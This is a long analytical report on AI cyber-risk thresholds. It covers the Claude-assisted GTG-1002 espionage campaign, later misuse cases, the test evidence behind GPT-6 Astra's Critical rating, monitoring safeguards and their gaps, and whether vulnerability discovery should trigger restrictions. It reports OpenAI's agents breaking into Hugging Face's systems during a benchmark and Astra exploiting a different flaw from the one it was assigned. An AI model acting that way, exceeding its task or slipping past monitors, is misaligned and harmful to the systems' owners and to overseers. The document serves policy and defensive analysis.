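Republicans on the House committee called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description is fair, but it makes a definition that requires a yes or no hard to apply. The table applies the published definitions to the campaign as if each company had been judging Claude.

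| Definition | Would the model have counted? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: operations | Doubtful | People approved the major steps |
| OpenAI, High: vulnerabilities | Probably, if it succeeded often enough | Claude found and exploited flaws in real networks |
| OpenAI, Critical: both clauses | No | No reported zero-days and no novel strategy |
| OpenAI, December 2025 description of High | Probably | Meaningful help is enough, though "stealthy" is debatable |
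| OpenAI, legal framework | Tier 1, perhaps Tier 2 | The methods were known, and the user was a well-resourced group |
| Google 1.0: autonomy | No | The attacks were neither fully automated nor opportunistic |
| Google 2.0: autonomy | Probably | A drastic cut in cost was enough |
| Google 2.0: uplift | Borderline | The cost had to fall by a factor of ten |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1: added harm | Unknown | Nobody has published an estimate of the harm |
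| Anthropic, current policy | No threshold to meet | None |

Under OpenAI's either-or structure, meeting one clause is enough. The operations clause seems to fit a campaign that ran from reconnaissance to theft, but the approvals count against it. The vulnerability clause is easier to meet because it requires only flaws that attackers can use in practice, not rare skill. OpenAI's legal framework gives almost the opposite impression, since it places help with known methods in its lowest tier.

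The campaign came close to Google's factor-of-ten threshold. Graham estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. If a group replaced ten salaries with one, its labour costs would fall exactly tenfold, but after it built the framework and paid for Claude, the overall reduction would be below the threshold. Google dropped both the factor of ten and the autonomy level about a week after Anthropic detected the campaign, and nearly two months before Anthropic announced it.

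Several of these verdicts depend on the operators' approvals, which are poor evidence of what the model could have done without them. The operators designed the framework to stop and wait for approval. A spy agency has good reasons to want this however capable its model is, because a clumsy intrusion into a foreign ministry has diplomatic consequences. An extortion case from earlier in 2025 also suggests that approvals may reflect the operators' preferences rather than the model's limits. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal in that case let Claude decide which data to steal and work out how much ransom to demand. GTG-1002's operators kept the decision about data for themselves. Anthropic still considers the espionage campaign more autonomous, because people intervened much less often.

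Real misuse therefore gives a lower bound on how autonomously a model can operate. To find out whether Claude could have run the campaign without human approvals, a developer would have to remove them in a test and see how far Claude got despite inventing credentials.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers first objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they were among the victims. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* added that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools. It contrasted this with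 a report from the security company Volexity a month earlier, which included indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That partly answers the complaint about defenders. It doesn't help anyone check the 80 to 90% estimate, since indicators could show that an attack happened but not how much of it a person did. Graham repeated the estimate under oath, which makes an error more serious but adds no new evidence.

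The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and already detectable. Anthropic agrees about the techniques, so this objection is mostly about how alarmed people should be. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought the AI's role in directing them was new.

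In the same article, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" and suggested that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. If she is right, Claude added little by linking the steps, and we can learn much less from the case about dangerous models. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly noted that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

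Someone could test this by running the framework with and without Claude, as Singer and colleagues did when they removed parts of their toolkit. Nobody has published such a comparison for GTG-1002. The need for constant validation supports Mitrokotsa's view. But conventional scripts can't read an unfamiliar database and judge which records a foreign intelligence service would want, and Anthropic reported the most autonomy in the phase that required this.

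Better evidence about this kind of attack has since come from outside the AI companies. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, exploit scripts and the attackers' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-pro for tasks including reworking exploits and creating phishing pages. They had breached government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. This was a different campaign, so it can't confirm Anthropic's percentage, but the attackers' own files show that hackers were using Claude Code in real intrusions.

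### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. This is a higher proportion than GTG-1002 managed, although the hacktivist's targets were probably easier.

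The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another criminal who used a framework of several AI agents.

In most respects these cases follow the 2025 pattern. People still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. The methods are mostly familiar, including stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but saw no malicious hacking with its more capable Mythos-class models. Attackers did not need the models with the strongest component skills to run campaigns against dozens of organisations.

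One difference weakens an argument critics made in 2025. Klein had called the framework the hardest part to build, which suggested that few groups could copy the campaign. By 2026, anyone could download a public framework that did much of the same job, and several of the attackers had.

Rarer skills have also begun to appear. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security and network products for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. A component-skill threshold that would have missed the model used in the GTG-1002 campaign might have caught the models used in these two cases.

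Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. It did publish indicators of compromise this time, and security experts largely welcomed the report.

The cases range from criminals who left agents running for hours or days to Russian spies who made each targeting decision themselves. Anthropic warns against assuming that the more autonomous attacks are more dangerous, because autonomy makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous but doesn't determine how much damage each one does. A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises Anthropic found. None of those compromises would have made the model count as a cyber hazard under a threshold that required full autonomy.

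## What evidence put GPT-6 Astra over OpenAI's Critical threshold?

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without running a whole attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended systems. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra could break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system by itself, but much less evidence that it could devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened organisation. The published case therefore relies mainly on Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, and whether that ability meets the threshold depends on how many systems count as "many".

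### Ruling a model in and ruling it out

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and some expert assessments. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

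With an either-or threshold, ruling a model out is harder than ruling it in, because a model that meets either clause gets the rating. To rule it out, a developer has to show that it meets neither.

OpenAI had faced this problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol spend several days at a time searching widely used, hardened software for flaws. Sol found promising bugs but never turned them into a full exploit chain, mostly because it was poor at judging which bugs deserved more work. This was good evidence that Sol did not meet the zero-day clause. OpenAI listed no test of its own for the novel-strategies clause, so the evidence on that clause came from outside testers. In AISI's tests, Sol completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended 32-step range, in 7 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a range of similar difficulty with antivirus software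 on every machine, Sol got as far as step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished.

Sol had already found valuable zero-days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one in fully updated phones and another in a popular database server, which Irregular thought would take an experienced person several days to find and exploit. In another test, Sol noticed a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. Sol had a working exploit within five hours of the merge, four days before the fix reached users.

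Even so, OpenAI did not classify Sol as Critical. It said Sol had produced no working exploits of "critical severity" against the hardened software in its standard configuration. This supports reading "all severity levels" as requiring exploits of the most severe kind, and suggests that a serious zero-day in an ordinary product isn't enough.

### What the benchmarks tested

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, covers six cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had retired its older capture-the-flag and web-application tests because they had become too easy for its models. It had also replaced the test it used to classify Sol as below Critical.

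| Benchmark | Material | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | Exploitation |
| ExploitBench, refreshed by OpenAI | 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | Exploitation |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Exploitation |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 known flaws in V8 and Firefox's equivalent | Discovery |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs supplied without source code | Reverse engineering |
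| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all involving zero-days | Discovery and exploitation |

Sandbox Bench is the only one of the six that was built to test both halves of the zero-day clause, discovery and exploitation. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges and Sol on 1. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of the fourteen file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic.

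OpenAI modelled these challenges on software it uses internally, so they are relevant to its fear that a model might hack OpenAI. But they are weak evidence that a model could hack hardened targets. OpenAI wanted to learn where to strengthen its first layer of defence, and it says its security doesn't depend on this software, because other layers of defence surround the software.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This doesn't show that it can exploit every flaw reliably, because a flaw earns full credit if any one of five attempts takes full control. A model that succeeded on 60% of its attempts at every flaw would still get a perfect score about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then remembered a different flaw from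 2024 and used that to get in. Remembering old flaws would help an attacker against outdated software, but it isn't evidence that Astra can exploit new ones.

OpenAI built the refreshed version to deal with this, using 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra took control far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens, in a configuration meant for approved defenders. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Those discoveries are better evidence for the clause than the perfect score on the original test, since Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

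ExploitGym gives the model a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Astra again beat Sol while using fewer tokens. A judge checks that the model exploited the intended flaw, which would have disallowed the shortcut Astra took on ExploitBench. OpenAI kept the environment offline throughout. This precaution was important because OpenAI's agents had been running ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

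SEC-bench Pro tests discovery, but of flaws that people have already found. OpenAI decided that the public grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it added an AI agent to do this. The change makes the new results hard to compare with those in Sol's system card.

On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. The benchmark's 262 programs are variants of only 19 originals, so it is narrower than its size suggests. But it is the only benchmark on the list that isolates the skill of working without source code, as attackers often must.

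OpenAI's written account of Astra's cyber tests gives no indicative thresholds, though OpenAI states them for the biology tests. Astra did much better than Sol on the cyber benchmarks, but no published pass mark connected that improvement to the Critical level. The rating was a matter of judgement, and two expert-supervised tests probably mattered most.

### A browser in 41 hours

For these tests, OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra a goal, a target's source code and ordinary research tools such as debuggers. Astra worked in the Codex coding agent, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The specialists could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

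The first target was a widely used, hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and built an exploit chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The specialists then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. A victim would only have had to open a web page file for Astra's commands to run on the computer.

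The other target was a hardened operating system's kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and could turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control. OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to do this, but the system card says Astra used one of them. Either way, this was privilege escalation, so an attacker would already need an account on the machine.

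The hours measure elapsed time, not the sub-agents' combined working time. If all 64 sub-agents had run throughout the browser test, they would have worked a combined total of more than 2,600 hours.

The clause requires the model to do this "without human intervention", and Astra very nearly did. The specialists contributed no hacking knowledge, but they noticed the missing protections and set the follow-up task. An attacker working with Astra would have learned that protections were missing when the exploit failed on a normal copy of the browser. Sol hadn't produced a full chain even though people had supervised and redirected its campaigns over several days. The set-ups differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the model.

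Testing Astra with tools doesn't weaken the case for the rating either, because the framework refers to "a tool-augmented model". OpenAI used a standard coding agent, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary attackers than one that depended on a secret toolkit.

### The thinner case for whole attacks

None of OpenAI's own tests for Astra covered an attack on an organisation. The evidence for the novel-strategies clause came from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and Sol completed 6. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%, respectively.

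Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds the networks from scratch so that models can't rely on memory. The scenarios include simulated employees, some more easily fooled than others, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. AISI's best-known ranges have no active defenders, so in this respect CyScenarioBench is closer to a real attack.

It is still a poor test of the clause, which requires a novel strategy and a hardened target. Irregular designs each scenario around an attack tree, which maps the routes an attacker could take and what each one requires. A model can choose well among those routes without inventing anything. The simulated companies also contain misconfigured and outdated systems for the model to find. Success therefore shows that Astra can plan, adapt and recover from mistakes over a long attack, which matters a great deal for real attackers, but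 it doesn't show that Astra can devise a novel strategy against a hardened target.

In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra averaged 100% in network attack and exploitation, but evasion remained its weak point at 52%, one percentage point above Sol. Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks, and given those averages, both must have been evasion tasks.

Astra succeeded in 59% of the long scenarios. If each had required one evasion step of average difficulty, with no retries, its success rate could not have exceeded its evasion score of 52%. The scenarios must therefore have required less stealth than that or allowed retries. A company with a good security team might force an attacker to evade detection repeatedly. At 52% per attempt, Astra would get past two such steps 27% of the time and four 7% of the time.

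OpenAI hasn't said which clause of the Critical threshold Astra met, but its plain-language summary of the threshold, repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026), covers only the zero-day clause. The evidence published by September would not have justified a Critical rating under the novel-strategies clause alone. AISI's December result on its Zero Energy range has since made the case that Astra meets that clause much stronger.

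### Were there "many" hardened systems?

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the benchmark that supplies the largest body of evidence about real products. Irregular gives a model a real phone, database, browser or other system and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. It plants no flaws in these systems and doesn't suggest how to attack them. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34.

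On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra also found a flaw in a popular database system that let it run commands on the server. Together with the browser and kernel exploits, these successes cover a wide range of severity, including the highest levels, so Astra satisfies "all severity levels" on any sensible reading.

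The evidence for "many real-world systems" is also good, but the 86 solved challenges cover fewer than 86 products, since one phone can be the target of several challenges. Some challenges also use old versions with known flaws, so solving them doesn't necessarily require a zero-day.

The term "hardened" makes these results difficult to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty band, called Elite. Both accounts can be true in several ways.

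One possible explanation is that the targets differed. Astra also exploited a browser in Irregular's tests, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. Irregular notes that a complete attack would also need a sandbox escape. OpenAI's test required that escape, and Astra managed it. Neither organisation has published a precise definition of "hardened", so Irregular's "fully hardened" may describe a stricter standard than the ordinary protections of a public browser release.

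Irregular and OpenAI may also have allowed different amounts of effort. Irregular fixes a time or token budget for each challenge, while OpenAI let Astra run for 41 hours with dozens of sub-agents. AISI's work on token budgets shows that a model can fail a hard task because the tester stopped it early. If Irregular's budgets were smaller, that might explain much of the disagreement.

Chance could explain the rest. If Astra can break 20% of hardened targets, it would fail all seven Elite challenges about 21% of the time, so Irregular's result wouldn't be surprising. A developer that tried ten such targets would expect two successes. OpenAI says it ran "several" of these long tests and describes two successes, but it doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

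The Elite label is only a prediction, since Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand. These estimates are rough. Astra solved 63% of Easy challenges, but it solved a larger share of Hard ones (39%) than Medium ones (30%). Irregular also updates the benchmark as products change and warns against comparing results from different dates. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in its earlier assessment and 34 of 226 in the later one, but this doesn't show that Sol improved.

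By a strict count, OpenAI has described only two hardened, real-world systems that Astra fully broke. Its stated reason for the Critical level is the danger of someone who could exploit "all software", which implies success against many different products. OpenAI could reply that each product runs on a vast number of machines, so one exploit puts many systems at risk, but that would still be success against only two products.

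The rating is still reasonable. Astra broke two well-defended products and solved dozens of challenges on other real systems, so it could probably break other hardened targets given enough time. A developer that required many successes before acting would also have to produce a dangerous new exploit for each one.

### What changed for development, monitoring and access

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions before the formal rating. On 7 August, it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also held back its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical.

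Inside the company, OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra-based models, and a new one must pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Automated systems monitor all of Astra's tool use. According to OpenAI, if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

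OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra can do harm before the monitor intervenes. Some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface also lack a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but can't link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

That gap matters because OpenAI rated Astra mainly on component skills but plans its safeguards around whole operations. Its worst-case scenarios are a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It also recognises that a user could assemble an attack from individually permissible requests spread over several sessions or accounts.

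The public can use Astra, but OpenAI blocks people outside its trusted-access programme from doing large-scale vulnerability research and developing exploit chains. Approved defenders can apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI first opened to a small group. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says this tier removes system-level guardrails, although the model may still refuse some requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

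OpenAI rated the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna lower than Astra, at High, when it released them later in September. It gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

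## Can vulnerability discovery be a trigger when defenders need it too?

Astra's rating depended mainly on its ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them. Software makers need to find flaws as much as attackers do, because they can't fix the ones nobody has found. If finding flaws were enough to make a model count as a cyber hazard, the restrictions would also affect the people who write patches, and by 2026 the rule might have covered many ordinary models. Exploit development is a better threshold because fewer models can do it and most repairs don't require it. But a rule based on exploits can miss a discovery that is dangerous because the flaw takes months or years to fix.

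### The appeal of discovery as a trigger

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) points out that, until recently, finding a serious flaw in major software took rare expertise and a lot of time. Claude Mythos Preview found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found another in a line of code that, according to Anthropic, automated tools had hit five million times without catching the flaw. A model that makes this skill widely available could remove a shortage that used to limit attackers.

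Discovery is also fairly easy to measure, because an evaluator can give a model some software and count the flaws that the maintainers confirm. It can provide early warning too. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising bugs in hardened software but couldn't turn them into a full exploit chain. Its successor could, so a discovery threshold might have caught the danger one model sooner.

However, every security patch also starts with the discovery of a flaw. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. If someone asks a model to check a login server's code for errors, the request looks the same whether it comes from the server's manufacturer or from a gang that wants to get into Harrow Freight. A threshold doesn't have to lead to a ban, but the obvious safeguard, a model that refuses to look for flaws, stops the manufacturer as well as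 the gang.

### Finding, proving, exploiting and fixing

Part of the difficulty is that "vulnerability research" covers four different acts.

| Act | What it produces | Value to a defender | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A suspected flaw and its location | Somewhere to look | Somewhere to look |
| Proving | An input that triggers the flaw | Shows that the report is real | A starting point for an exploit |
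| Exploiting | Code that reliably gives control | Shows how serious the flaw is | A way into unpatched systems |
| Fixing | A patch | Protection, once people install it | A clue to where the flaw was |

Finding a vulnerability involves two tasks, according to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, who founded AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting system. A model has to pick out the suspicious function from a program that may have hundreds of thousands of files, and then identify what is wrong with it.

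A long time can pass between finding a bug and exploiting it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug in PHP, a programming language most websites use. The bug had stumped human developers, but researchers using AI developed working exploits for it in two weeks.

A maintainer who has proved that a flaw exists can usually fix it without building an exploit, then use the input that triggers the flaw to test the patch. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) notes that a working exploit can still help defenders by confirming that a finding is not a false alarm, and penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, often need one. But defenders need exploits less often than attackers, who always need one to get in through a software flaw.

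For some flaws, discovery and exploitation are hard to separate. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how several models searched for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The weakness was in how AISI had set up its cloud systems, and the model proved it existed by carrying out the attack.

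### What defenders have found

Google's Big Sleep was one of the first AI agents to find flaws in widely used software, and in August 2025 Google announced a batch of 20 in open-source programs. That month DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

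OpenAI's Aardvark, which finds flaws and proposes patches, was in private beta by December 2025. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, and by June it had scanned more than 30 million code changes. OpenAI reports that people marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed and that automated checks classed over 500,000 as fixed. The automated count is weaker evidence, because a developer might have rewritten the code for an unrelated reason.

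The most detailed record comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

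*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes weekly hackathons in which staff from nine organisations used AI models to check the government's public code repositories for vulnerabilities. In a month they collected 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were new, and others were already known and under control. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

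### Repairs lag behind discoveries

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws on 22 May 2026 show how much work comes after a discovery.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
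| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked reports that they had asked for) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the share at about 6%, or 97 of 1,596. These figures are early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder makes a flaw public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement.

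But Anthropic also attributed the low numbers to overloaded maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many important projects depend on a handful of people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard that found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

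False reports add to defenders' workload. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* says that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty scheme in January 2026 after receiving seven AI-generated reports in a single week, none of which described a real flaw. By contrast, 91% of the Mythos Preview findings that people checked were real. But even good reports take time to assess. AISI found that having a model read source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered.

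Companies can move faster on their own code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company released a scanning tool to them. Through its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings in open-source projects and prepare patches before anything reaches the maintainers. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

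Widely used software needs more coordination. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers, researchers and security companies worked on the PHP flaws for two months before the fixes came out in October 2026. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan based on that experience. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan lets the maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

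### At what point do attackers gain more?

A flaw that a defender finds and fixes is gone for good. Until then, what an attacker gains depends on how quickly each side works. Let *P* be the number of days from the defender's discovery to the patch, *D* the days from the patch to its installation, and *E* the days an attacker needs to write an exploit after learning of the flaw. If attackers can find the flaw on the same day as the defender, they can use it for

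*P* + *D* − *E*

days, or not at all if the result is negative. Attackers who can't find flaws can still compare the software before and after the patch. They learn of the flaw *P* days later, so they can use it for *D* − *E* days.

Suppose the patch takes the two weeks that Anthropic reported. Harrow Freight installs updates after 60 days, while a browser that updates itself takes two days. A slow attacker needs 14 days to write an exploit, as in the PHP case, and a fast one needs a few hours, about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol took in one of Irregular's tests.

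| What the attackers can do | Days exposed: browser | Days exposed: Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Read patches, write exploits slowly | 0 | 46 |
| Find flaws, write exploits slowly | 2 | 60 |
| Read patches, write exploits quickly | 2 | 60 |
| Find flaws and write exploits quickly | 16 | 74 |

Harrow is vulnerable in every row, mostly because it is slow to install updates. The browser is fairly safe from attackers who are good at only discovery or only exploitation, but attackers who are good at both can use the flaw for more than two weeks. This supports OpenAI's decision to require both skills together in its component clauses.

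By the same calculation, discovery alone becomes more dangerous the longer a patch takes to write, because it adds up to *P* days to the attackers' window. If an overloaded maintainer took six months to write the patch, even attackers who wrote exploits slowly could use a flaw in the browser for 168 days (180 + 2 − 14), whereas they could not use it at all if they had to wait for the patch.

All this assumes that attackers would find the same flaw as the defender. Nobody knows how often that happens, but the security company Wiz independently found both PHP flaws that OpenAI's coalition was working on.

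### Do smaller models find the same flaws?

If any cheap model can find serious flaws, a discovery threshold would restrict advanced models without removing much danger. Fort argued in April 2026 that cheap models largely can. He gave small and openly available models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models he tried detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to detect. One small model reconstructed it in full, but another classified the code as robust.

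Fort had already done much of the searching. He gave each model the flawed function by itself, explained where its data came from, and in some cases added a hint about what to consider. He said this made the results an upper bound on what the models could do unaided.

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested how much this help mattered. It gave three leading models and two open ones the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts, they named the right function as their main finding only three times. On the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading models did this in 2 of 24 attempts when given the whole file and in all 24 when given only the function.

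Fort replies that good scaffolding narrows the search anyway, so a model inside it would also be given one function at a time. That is reasonable, but false alarms then become the problem. After a reader challenged him, he gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts. In a program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, a model with that error rate might flag all five along with about 6,700 sound ones. The real rate would probably be lower, since a repaired function looks much like a flawed one, but someone would still have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

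Other evidence supports Fort's position better than his own experiment does. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second company, Vidoc Security, used a free coding agent with two publicly available models. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, while both found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time. AISLE, using a mixture of models, has also had more than 180 new flaws confirmed by outsiders since mid-2025. When critics brought up the small-model tests in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort called those tests "toy experiments" and pointed to this record instead. The British government's hackathons led to a similar conclusion, that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code if people design the process well.

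So the ability to find vulnerabilities is no longer scarce for an organisation with good scaffolding and experts to check the results, though it probably still is for an amateur with a chatbot. The ability to develop exploits was still scarce in mid-2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, worked with AISI to evaluate Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. Kimi K3 did not gain full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models gained it on an average of 20.

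### Restricting the model but vetting defenders

AI companies have compromised by restricting a model when it meets the trigger, then giving vetted defenders access to abilities withheld from other users. OpenAI announced such a programme in December 2025. By June 2026 it offered GPT-5.5 with looser restrictions to most approved defenders, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to those whose work required it. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue and Red tiers in August.

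Anthropic reached much the same arrangement without a cyber threshold in its safety policy. In May 2026 it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview, so it kept the model from the public. It then gave access to about 150 organisations beyond the first 50, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A separate scheme lets security professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual safeguards.

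The purpose is to give defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Four months is enough time to write a patch that takes two weeks, or to coordinate one that takes two months. The head start doesn't help companies like Harrow that leave a published patch uninstalled, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

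OpenAI's *Defense Factory* lists another advantage for defenders, who can give AI agents direct access to their own code. This helps a company with private software more than an open-source project, whose code attackers can read as well.

The compromise also hinders people who are doing nothing wrong. Astra's standard safeguards block nearly all requests for proof-of-concept exploits, so a volunteer who wanted to check a bug report about their own program would usually get no help. OpenAI also warns that its monitoring may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to security. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused task and continue. In the API, a paused task stops entirely, so a company's automatic nightly code check might not finish.

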